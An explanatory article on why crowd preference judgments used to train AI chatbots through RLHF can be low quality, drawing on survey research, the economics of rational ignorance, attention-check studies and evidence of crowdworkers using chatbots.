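# Low-quality crowd preference judgments: what happens when raters lack information or personal stake, and what helps

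## How are crowd preference judgments collected, and what makes one low quality?

A preference judgment is a record of which of two options a person thinks is better. Companies that build AI chatbots collect thousands of these judgments by showing people a question with two model-written answers and asking which answer is better. They use the judgments to train the next version of the model or to rank models against each other. The people who judge, known as raters, include workers on online job platforms, contractors at outsourcing firms and ordinary users of the chatbot. Most raters gain nothing by choosing well, and they often know little about the subject or the person who asked the question.

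Developers put up with this because nobody has a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, though most people can recognise one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described how the company Anthropic trained an early assistant. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down. But Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found it still unclear how to collect feedback efficiently and without bias, especially on subjective matters.

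### From one click to a trained model

In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model to the raters' choices, then train the chatbot to produce responses that the second model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

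One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. Suppose the model writes two answers, A with five short tips and B with five longer ones, and a rater picks A. (OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.) The rater cannot see who asked or where the answer will appear. OpenAI told its raters to infer the asker's intention as best they could, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. To save money, it had only one rater judge most comparisons.

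The choice of A now becomes training data for the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects scores with choices. If r_A and r_B are the two scores, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the percentages.

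Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log P(the answer the rater chose) for each pair. Suppose the reward model currently scores A one point above B. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, and the correction is about 2.7 times as large in the second case. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore changes them more than a label that confirms them, whether the rater noticed something subtle or hit the wrong button.

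In the last step, the reward model replaces the raters. OpenAI's chatbot answered prompts from a set of 31,000 that had no human labels, and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Whatever the rater of the career question based their judgment on now has some influence on the answers other people get.

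A reward model's score predicts which response raters will choose, and the prediction can be accurate. Bai and colleagues found that the predictions of a reward model trained only on helpfulness judgments matched the Bradley–Terry curve very closely. But the predictions would have matched just as well if the raters had been choosing for poor reasons.

### Who the raters are

A few people can produce most of a crowd's preference judgments. Anthropic recruited crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and on the freelance site Upwork. At one stage, roughly 20 of the Mechanical Turk workers accounted for about 80% of the data. Workers wrote their own messages to the chatbot and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. Anthropic spot-checked their writing, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. It did not filter workers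 by the quality of their choices, and it largely let them decide what "helpful" meant.

Managed contractors work under closer supervision. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, gave them a screening test and detailed instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, a post on sociologist Antonio Casilli's site, quotes the Guardian's report on thousands of workers who rate Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. One described the pressure of finishing dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes.

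Ordinary users also provide judgments. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) notes that users are the best experts on their own questions, but that nobody rewards them for care, and the company can neither insert questions with known answers nor require users to judge the same pair twice. Visitors to public ranking sites such as Chatbot Arena are in a similar position, except that some are probably typing a question just to see what happens. They vote between answers from two unnamed models, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Such rankings often use the Elo scale from chess, on which a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 points.

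The most detailed public account of current practice comes from a leak. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, and summarizes what the user seems to want before rating and critiquing a set of replies. Contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for before and, in some cases, where they may live. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic also uses human review for users who turn the setting on, and that Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats.

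The summary of past chats gives raters more information than the InstructGPT raters had. But OpenAI also filters personal information out of the conversations before contractors see them, which leaves raters with less context. An asker's age, job or illness may be private, but a rater may also need to know it to tell whether the advice fits.

### Bad judgments without an answer key

For an arithmetic question, a judgment is bad if it favours the response with the wrong answer. The career question has no single correct answer, so defining bad judgments as incorrect ones would count every minority preference as an error.

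Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, got around this problem in a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's anonymised labels and reasons, including their own, and marked which made sense. A label counted as an error only if nobody who had given it still stood by their reason. In one pair, a newspaper's price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" in the first sentence and could reach $5 in the second. One person had called this a contradiction but later rejected that reasoning, although two colleagues accepted it. The four stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 reasons.

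A preference judgment is likewise low quality to the extent that the rater would withdraw it after reading both answers properly and learning the relevant facts. Under this definition, two raters can disagree and both do good work. The definition is hard to apply because a misinformed rater will stand by the same mistake a month later, so asking raters to judge again catches careless mistakes much better than mistakes caused by ignorance.

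At least four different things can lie behind a label that looks poor or puzzling:

- **Carelessness.** A rater clicks the left-hand answer without reading either. Cai and Li model this with an attentiveness number η between 0 and 1: the chance of picking A is 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where p is the share of people who prefer A. If p is 80%, a fully attentive rater picks A 80% of the time, a half-attentive one 65%, and an inattentive one 50%. This is a fault, though the pay scheme may deserve some of the blame.
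- **Missing knowledge.** A rater reads attentively and is fooled anyway. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that led nowhere. The judgment is faulty. Whether the rater is at fault is another matter, since Anthropic did not expect them to do much fact-checking.
- **No settled opinion.** Someone who has to score a chatbot's routine greeting must enter something, and next week may enter something quite different. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, call this a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person puts together while answering from whatever comes to mind, and which does carry some information. The rater has done nothing wrong in either case. The mistake is the developer's, if the developer files the answer as a firm preference.
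- **Real disagreement.** Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model answer ran to 356 words and another to 53. Some people want the reasons and some want a quick reply. This is no fault at all.

The necklace pair comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of two datasets in which several raters judged each pair. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and traced over 75% of the sampled cases to influences such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24% of the sampled cases. These findings are a strong reason to doubt that a dissenting label is usually bad, at least for everyday requests like these.

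Raters may also be answering different questions without knowing it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to someone else. The instructions are then at fault for disagreement that looks like a difference in taste, and Anthropic invited this problem by choosing to leave the word open. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) accounts for such cases by tracing disagreement to the data, the task or the annotator, and by separating systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation.

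### Agreement and consistency

Developers rarely know what caused a low-quality judgment. They can measure inter-rater agreement (how often different raters give the same answer to the same question) and test–retest consistency (how often one rater gives the same answer when asked the question again).

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that early experimenters noticed that the labels they were paying for did not match their own preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers and their hired raters agreed less than half the time, though raters were picking the best of several options, so chance agreement was well below 50%. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers responded to this kind of mismatch by giving raters paid training, office hours and occasional video calls.

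| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers and raters, judging sentiment | 44% |
| | Researchers and raters, judging summaries | 38% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers and raters | 77% |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% |
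| | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% |

In the last three projects, raters chose between two answers or made rankings that can be broken down into pairs, so raters choosing at random would agree about half the time. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If raters choose each option half the time, 73% agreement is a kappa of 0.46.

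Low agreement may not mean that the judgments are poor, although Bai and colleagues did call their 63% poor. In the summarising project, the researchers who wrote the instructions agreed with each other no more often than the raters agreed with them. On the hardest pairs, the researchers agreed about 65% of the time, or about 95% where they had talked the pairs over. Talking may have shown them what they had missed, or some of them may have given way; we can't tell which from the percentage. Leaving out raters with low agreement did not improve the reward model. At OpenAI, raters who had skipped the screening test agreed with each other more than those who had passed it, which would be odd if agreement measured quality.

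The rate at which raters agree is hard to interpret because carelessness and real disagreement can produce the same figure. If 32% of raters flip coins and the rest all give the same answer to each question, two raters drawn at random will agree 73% of the time. A crowd with no careless raters will have the same agreement rate if it is unanimous on 46% of the questions and evenly split on the rest because of stable differences in taste. A remedy for coin-flipping would be useless or harmful in the second crowd.

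Even researchers with the full data may have to guess why crowd judgments are poor. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 crowdworkers judge the behaviour of AI assistants. Their agreement with the average of the other raters was weak, at 0.32 on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance. When the researchers reviewed cases where the crowd and an AI judge differed, they tended to side with the AI. They suggested that the workers may have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time.

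Asking the same person twice helps to separate some of the causes, because someone with a settled taste should make the same choice both times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge 75 pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much" better and 58.6% where they had said "slightly". An overall rate of 68% is low for people judging answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, who knew exactly who was asking and why, though with so few comparisons the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

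A high repeat rate would not have shown that the judgments were good. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer is consistent as long as the answers stay in place, and someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will do so again next week. Repeat rate is more useful alongside agreement between raters. If raters repeat their own choices but differ from each other, real disagreement or a vague instruction is the more likely explanation. If they neither repeat their choices nor agree, carelessness or the lack of any opinion is more likely. Even when both measures are high, raters may lack knowledge, since a whole crowd can prefer the answer with the dead link and make the same choice three days later.

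## Why would people give answers they have not thought about or know little about?

A rater who hasn't read either answer still has to choose one, and that choice looks the same in the data as a careful one. Economists and psychologists were explaining this behaviour in voters and survey respondents decades before chatbots were trained. They suggested that people may not find the effort worthwhile, may have no opinion to report, or may make one up while answering.

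### When ignorance makes sense

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, the economist Downs (1957) argued that most voters have good reason to know little about politics. Even free information takes time to read and digest, and he reasoned that people should gather more only if they expect to gain more from it than they give up to get it. A voter gains only if the information moves their vote from the worse party to the better one and that vote decides the election. Suppose the better party would leave a voter $10,000 better off, and the chance of casting the deciding vote is one in ten million. Voting for the better party is then worth a tenth of a cent on average, which is too little for most people to bother reading a manifesto.

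Everyone would gain from a well-informed electorate, but each voter gets the benefit whether or not they read up on the issues, so most people leave the reading to others. Downs made a stronger claim in his book of the same year, writing that the voter "refuses to get enough information to discover his true views" (quoted by DBx, 2017, on the blog Cafe Hayek). On this account, voters can be ignorant of their own preferences as well as of the facts.

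Raters are in a similar position. When OpenAI had a single rater judge most comparisons, that rater's choice settled the comparison. But one comparison makes very little difference to the finished chatbot, and any improvement benefits everyone who uses it, which may not include the rater.

Downs argued by deduction and offered no survey data, though he pointed to facts that his argument would explain. For example, tariffs tend to favour a few producers over a great many consumers. People usually earn their income from one or two sources and spend it on hundreds of things, so studying the tariff on a product is worth the effort for its producers but not for their customers.

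Some people follow politics closely anyway, which is a difficulty for Downs's theory. Downs replied that they may enjoy it, expect a close election, or want to influence other voters or the government. The first explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any well-informed voter can be said to enjoy politics. The second is easier to check. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, an essay on political ignorance, reports that voters remained very ignorant around the 2000 US presidential election, although such a close contest might have led them to learn more. This doesn't refute Downs, because one vote almost never decides even a close national election.

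Other critics say that voters can get by on shortcuts, such as a party label, without knowing much. According to the essay, shortcuts don't make up for voters' ignorance and sometimes make it worse.

### What a good judgment has to be worth

Downs's rule can be turned into a small model of a rater. The rater chooses an amount of effort, e, to make the following as large as possible:

b·q(e) − c(e)

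Here q(e) is the chance of judging well with effort e, b is what a good judgment is worth to the rater, and c(e) is the dollar cost of that effort. Judging well means making a choice the rater would stand by if properly informed.

Suppose a rater can either click at once, which is free and gives a 0.50 chance of judging well, or spend $1 worth of time reading carefully, which raises the chance to 0.75. If judging well is worth b dollars to the rater, clicking at once is worth 0.50b and reading is worth 0.75b − 1. Reading is better only if 0.25b is more than 1, so b has to exceed $4.

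If the two answers are about a drug interaction and the rater has no medical knowledge, careful reading still costs $1, but q stays at 0.50. Reading is then worth 0.50b − 1, a dollar less than clicking at once, however large b is.

| Worth of a good judgment to the rater (b) | Click at once | Read carefully, with the knowledge | Read carefully, without the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | −$1 | −$1 |
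| $2 | $1 | $0.50 | $0 |
| $4 | $2 | $2 | $1 |
| $8 | $4 | $5 | $3 |
| $100 | $50 | $74 | $49 |

Whether raters think before answering depends on how much they gain by judging well (b), and pay alone doesn't determine that. With no checks, someone paid a flat $10 per task has no more financial reason to read than someone paid $1, but has more reason to finish the task and start another. Bonuses and checks are meant to raise b, which can also include pride in the work or concern for the person who asked.

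Careful reading helps raters less when they know little about the subject. If it raises q only from 0.50 to 0.55, b has to exceed $20 for reading to be worthwhile, so a reward that is large enough for an expert may be too small for a novice. A novice might also look things up. If $9 of research plus $1 of reading brings q to 0.75, the effort is worthwhile once b exceeds $40. A large stake can therefore lead raters to find some of the information they lack, but they cannot look up the age or medical history of an anonymous asker.

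Knowing the subject does not give a rater a stake in the answer either. A pharmacist who would judge the drug question well 95% of the time after careful reading needs a b of only $2.22 to make the reading worthwhile. If b is zero, the pharmacist clicks an answer right away like everyone else. Paying raters to be careful would fix this problem, but it would not help a rater without medical knowledge, who needs the facts or should pass the task to someone who has them.

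The effort model can overestimate how accurate uninformed raters are, because it assumes that careful reading never makes their judgments worse. If reading draws a rater's attention to misleading features, such as the dead links that Anthropic's crowdworkers liked, q can fall below 0.50. The rater won't know this, and may read even more carefully when the stake is high.

### Good-enough answers

People can also put in less effort than a question requires. Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling for a satisfactory solution instead of looking for the best one. The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys in 1991 and restated the theory in *Survey Research* (1999). To answer a question properly, people have to work out what it means, search their memory, combine what they find into a judgment, and match that judgment to one of the options. In weak satisficing, they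 go through all four steps, but less thoroughly. In strong satisficing, they skip the memory search and the judgment, and pick an answer that looks reasonable or pick at random.

A weak satisficer comparing two pieces of career advice might read the left-hand one, find it acceptable, and skim the other. A strong satisficer might click on the left-hand one without evaluating either.

Krosnick expected people to satisfice more when the task is harder, their ability is lower, or they are less motivated. He thought motivation depends partly on how tired people are, how much the topic matters to them, and whether they think the questionnaire will do any good.

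Krosnick's best evidence comes from the order of the options. People who read a list and take the first acceptable option will favour the early ones. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, people will tend to favour the last options, which are freshest in their minds. Earlier studies had seemed to contradict each other, but Krosnick found a consistent pattern once he separated written lists from spoken ones. Every order effect in the studies of written lists favoured the early options, and nearly all the effects in the studies of spoken lists favoured the late ones. The effects were also larger among people with weaker cognitive skills, and a 1927 study had found that they grew as questions got harder and respondents got tired.

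Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, tried a different test on a national survey of American adults. About a third of the 1,468 respondents rated how important it is for a child to have each of thirteen qualities, such as honesty, good manners and tidiness. Almost 10% gave all thirteen the same rating, and another 10.9% gave the same rating to all but one or two. People with less education varied their ratings less.

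But someone who calls honesty, good manners and self-control all "extremely important" may mean it. Krosnick and Alwin conceded that their measure was rather crude, but showed that removing the people who varied their ratings least brought the results closer to those of surveys that force people to rank the qualities. The correlation between valuing conformity and valuing independence went from −0.12 to as low as −0.47. This only partly defends the measure, because ranking makes people trade one quality against another even if they see no conflict between them. The order effects are more convincing evidence, because hardly anyone sincerely prefers an option for being first on the list.

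Krosnick and Alwin predicted that parents would take more care than other people over questions about children, but parents varied their ratings no more than anyone else. Parents care about children, but nothing in their own lives depended on whether they told an interviewer that manners matter more than tidiness. In the effort model, b is the value of a good answer, which can be zero even when the topic matters a great deal to the rater. A rater with diabetes may likewise have nothing to gain by carefully comparing two chatbot answers about it.

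### Answers with no opinion behind them

People who have no opinion on a question can't find one by trying harder. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) studied Americans who answered the same policy questions in two interviews about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side both times, and 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

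Converse had three rounds of interviews, and people's answers in the first round predicted their answers in the third just as well as those in the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second-round answers should have been the better predictor. He argued that the only plausible simple explanation was that some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered as though they were flipping a coin.

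Converse tested this explanation on the question where he thought it most likely to hold, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. It fitted almost perfectly, and fewer than 20% of the electorate appeared to have a real opinion. It fitted the other questions less well, which he put down to a small third group who really had changed their minds.

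The coin-flippers are hard to pick out. If a share s of the public has fixed opinions and everyone else flips a coin, the share who take the same side twice is

s + (1 − s)/2.

If 13 people in 20 give the same answer in two interviews, the model implies that 30% have a real opinion and the other 70% choose between the two answers at random. A quarter of that 70% would give the same answer in all three interviews by chance. They make up 17.5% of the public, so more than a third of the people who answered consistently in all three interviews would have had no opinion. A developer who kept only the raters with consistent answers would therefore still keep some who answered at random.

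Bad wording cannot be the whole reason answers changed, even if it led some people with real opinions to understand a question differently each time. Converse found that answers to the same questions were much more stable among people who cared enough about a subject to bring it up themselves elsewhere in the interview. The stability of their answers on that subject approached that of party loyalty.

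Vague wording could be part of the problem, since people who care about an issue are probably also better at guessing what a vague question means. Converse noted that the housing question didn't make clear whether government or business stood to gain, and that many people would make "rather capricious constructions" of it. People who are trying to make sense of an unclear question aren't answering quite at random.

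One remedy is to let people say that they have no opinion. Krosnick and Alwin describe a case in which the survey researchers Schuman and Presser examined opinions on whether Russian leaders wanted to get along with the United States and whether Arab nations wanted peace with Israel. The two sets of answers were strongly correlated. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, and the researchers left out those who said no, the correlation dropped to zero. So people without opinions may create a pattern that isn't there, which is worse than adding random noise. Krosnick and Alwin were careful about this conclusion because people who do have an opinion can also say "don't know" to avoid working it out.

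Chatbot raters usually judge something more concrete than a question about the role of government. Ghafouri and colleagues, who brought Converse's idea into the debate about RLHF, accept that many raters have real preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect problems when raters make unfamiliar or value-laden judgments, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

### Preferences made on the spot

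People can form a preference while answering a question, so their answer is less than a settled opinion but more than a random choice. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often do this, and that the way a researcher asks the question affects the preference they form.

In an experiment at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, gamblers considered two bets played with 25-cent chips. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets win nine chips on average. The gamblers chose between the bets, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose each bet about equally often, but 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

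According to Slovic, naming a price draws people's attention to the amounts of money. They start from the 79 chips and don't adjust far enough down for the small chance of winning them. When they choose, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. In a later study, replacing the cash prizes with things like a dinner for two cut the rate of reversals from 41% to 24%. That is what one would expect if naming a price makes people focus on prizes that are also in money.

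Choosing also encourages people to look for a reason they could give to someone else. Researchers described two road-safety programmes, and 67% of respondents chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by their numbers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. If raters behave the same way, asking them to choose between two answers could produce a different winner from asking them to score each answer.

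Economists suspected that the people in these experiments had no incentive to think or had misunderstood the task. David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding and listed thirteen possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists. They offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the study. The preference reversals persisted. Another economist put the cash on the desk in front of participants and increased the possible losses. Reversals became somewhat less common, but many remained.

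Raising b alone did not eliminate the reversals. Researchers finally eliminated them in experimental markets, where people made repeated decisions, got feedback and paid harsh penalties for inconsistency. A rater who chooses between two pieces of career advice gets no such feedback and will probably never find out whether the advice worked.

Even the market experiments couldn't show which of a person's conflicting answers was the true preference, and there may not have been one. Slovic and his colleagues Gregory and Lichtenstein therefore wanted survey designers to work "as architects", helping people build a preference they could defend. For raters, that might mean laying out the relevant considerations before asking them to choose.

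### When nothing follows from the answer

Economists have to ask people how much they value clean air or wetlands because neither has a market price. They usually ask what someone would pay, but people may name a different amount when they don't have to hand over the money, a difference called hypothetical bias. In 28 studies that used the same method for hypothetical and real payments, the median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, with a few ratios far higher. The typical overstatement was therefore about a third, much less than the doubling or tripling that many economists had believed. Asking more people the same hypothetical question won't remove this error, because it is systematic.

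*Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018) covers a much larger set of 131 studies and looks at what reduces the gap. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, the gap shrank by 95% when researchers stressed the importance and value of honest answers. Some earlier studies had cast doubt on whether such measures work. It would also be rash to expect the same improvement from people who rate chatbots, since they aren't being asked to pay for anything.

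Economists define a "consequential" survey more strictly. Under Carson and Groves's definition, quoted in Zawojska (2019), respondents must think that the results could influence what an agency does, and they must care about the outcome. Later guidance adds that they must expect to pay for it. For example, a survey might ask a single yes-or-no question about a new park that would cost each household $50. If answering yes makes the park and the bill more likely, someone who would rather keep the $50 has a reason to say no. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) extended this theory to surveys that ask a series of questions, and also ran a field experiment.

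A developer can make raters' choices count without an answer key, which suits preference judgments because there is no correct necklace to reward raters for picking. But telling raters that their choices will train a chatbot meets only half of Carson and Groves's definition. The raters also have to care how the chatbot turns out, and a contractor who never uses it may not. Downs's problem also applies, because a rater can believe that the whole dataset matters and still think that one more label makes no difference.

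What researchers tell respondents may also differ from what respondents believe, and Zawojska treats the two separately. In *Impact of consequentiality in willingness to accept*, Villanueva Rodríguez, Barreiro-Hurlé and Rodríguez-Entrena (2025) focused on belief. They asked farmers about joining environmental schemes for payment, and reasoned that farmers who thought the survey had consequences would find it more credible and answer more realistically.

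Believing that a survey counts can also distort answers. Sun's *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk* considers people who think the government will act on the survey but doubt it will deliver the project. Someone who values a park at $100 but sees only a 60% chance it will open might sensibly offer $60. An analyst who took $60 as the park's value to that person would underestimate it by $40.

Raters' preferences about AI systems can also depend on what they expect to happen next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that changing people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities could shift their preferences. They give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who expects perfect steering may prefer the cliff road, and one who doesn't will prefer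 the longer road. Both may care equally about the car arriving safely, but at least one of them is wrong about how well it drives.

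## How often do raters answer without paying attention?

There is no good public figure for how often preference raters answer carelessly. The closest evidence comes from psychologists, who recruit survey respondents on some of the same platforms and include attention checks in their surveys. An attention check is an item that almost anyone who reads it will get right, such as a simple sum or an instruction to select "strongly agree".

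### Attention checks in online surveys

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, compared four paid platforms and a pool of university students. They took no money from the platforms, whereas staff of two of them, Prolific and CloudResearch, have published rival claims about whose respondents are better. Around 500 people from each source took the same eight-minute survey. These are the percentages who failed each check:

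| Check | MTurk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a text box empty | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Work out 3 × 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Select "strongly agree" | 6.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Avoid claiming a type of colour-blindness that doesn't exist | 11.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Recall a colour named in the consent form | 24.2 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 7.2 |

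On Mechanical Turk (MTurk), failure rates on attention checks range from 1% to 24%, depending on the check. The highest rate comes from a check on the consent form, and people who skip the form may still read the questions.

Other checks give very different results. Prolific's *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* describes a comparison in which only 69% of Prolific's own respondents passed both checks, against 48% on MTurk and 22% on Qualtrics. The ranking of the platforms also varies. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, a lenient rule (pass two checks out of three) excluded hardly anyone on MTurk but between a fifth and a quarter of the people on Qualtrics.

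Some careless people pass an attention check by luck. If they choose at random among five options, a fifth of them will pick "strongly agree" and pass, so a 6.2% failure rate would mean that about 7.8% were careless. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" for every item will always pass. A gold question in a preference task usually has two options, so half of those answering at random would pass, and the failure rate would need to be doubled to estimate how many were careless.

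Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, tested for careless answers using 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Prolific and a similar platform called Connect, people who agreed with one statement mostly disagreed with the other. On MTurk, answers to 26 of the 27 pairs were positively correlated, so people who said they talked a lot were more likely to say they rarely talked. Kay then removed everyone who had rushed, repeated one answer for over half the survey or failed at least two of four checks. This excluded 47% of the sample, but two-thirds of the pairs were still positively correlated. At the individual level, 48% of respondents on MTurk tended to answer contradictory statements alike, compared with 1% on Connect and none on Prolific.

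Random answers can't explain a reversed correlation, because they would only pull it towards zero. People who click down one column, or alternate between "agree" and "strongly agree", can push it past zero. The equivalent habit in a preference task is always choosing the left-hand answer, which does less damage if the developer randomizes which answer appears on the left.

*Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* uses Douglas and colleagues' data to compare attention checks with a statistical model. The model separates people whose answers depend on what a statement says from people whose answers don't. On MTurk, the attention checks classified 85.6% of respondents as attentive, while the model classified only 47% to 59% that way, depending on which personality trait the questions measured. On Prolific the two methods were closer, at 96.9% for the checks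 and 88% to 95% for the model.

The 85.6% figure is a little doubtful. According to the reanalysis, only a fifth of respondents passed all five checks, but the failure rates in the table imply that more than three-quarters did, so the researchers may have scored one check differently. A large gap remains either way. MTurk respondents averaged 44.6 failures per 100 people, and anyone who passed fewer than four checks failed at least two, so at least 77% must have passed four or more.

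Failing a check doesn't always mean that someone was careless. Douglas and colleagues mention a respondent who read the statement "All my friends are aliens" and reasoned that we're all aliens if there is life elsewhere. Others may not understand the language, and paying them to concentrate wouldn't help. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman of CloudResearch found people abroad with little or no English who take surveys for money. Kay's data fit that account rather well. When he asked the unfiltered MTurk sample whether they were a large language model, 27% answered "English".

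Kay also quotes an estimate that 74% of MTurk respondents are careless, which comes from Douglas and colleagues' strictest measure. That measure rejected anyone who admitted that their own data were poor, and anyone who shared a location with another respondent, which may be a sign of fraud but isn't inattention.

Developers sometimes use attention tests to check preference raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, reports that 9.4% of the training tasks were attention tests. The researchers removed more than 350 raters who had failed several quality or performance checks. They mainly responded to problems by giving raters more guidance, so the number removed probably leaves out many raters who were careless at some point.

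The MTurk figures are relevant to datasets like Anthropic's early one, which came partly from MTurk workers. They are a poor guide to how often contractors answer without paying attention when they have passed a screening test and have a supervisor.

### Work handed to AI

Some workers pass the task to a chatbot. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the first well-known estimate of how many. The researchers paid MTurk workers $1 each to summarize the abstract of a medical paper. They trained a classifier to tell older, human-written summaries from ChatGPT's, then ran it on 46 new ones. It labelled 21 of them (46%) as AI-written at an ordinary cutoff and 15 (33%) at a very strict one. Keystroke records showed that five summaries were typed without any pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human, which is some evidence that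 it works. With only 46 summaries, even the strict estimate could be off by more than ten percentage points.

A larger study followed on Prolific that July. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used AI on the same kind of task. In a second round with 720 workers, the estimate was 28% when nobody discouraged AI use, and 16% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use it and showed them the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy. Of 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use, such as impossibly fast work, only 11 admitted it when asked afterwards.

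Two years later, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants. About 9% had submitted text that they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter them. This is lower than the earlier figure of a third, but it doesn't show that AI use fell, because the tasks were different and a keystroke count misses anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer.

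Supervisors may not notice this kind of shortcut, because the work often looks good. The participants caught by their keystrokes outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations. In the 2023 Prolific study, AI-written summaries kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for human-written ones. AI use is also not always a sign of inattention. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also use chatbots for advice or translation.

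Raters who only choose between two answers have less reason to use AI than these workers, who had to summarize medical abstracts, because choosing takes one click. Contractors who must also write a critique of each answer have more reason to use it, as the summarizers did. If they ask a chatbot which answer is better, the developer gets the chatbot's preference instead of a human's.

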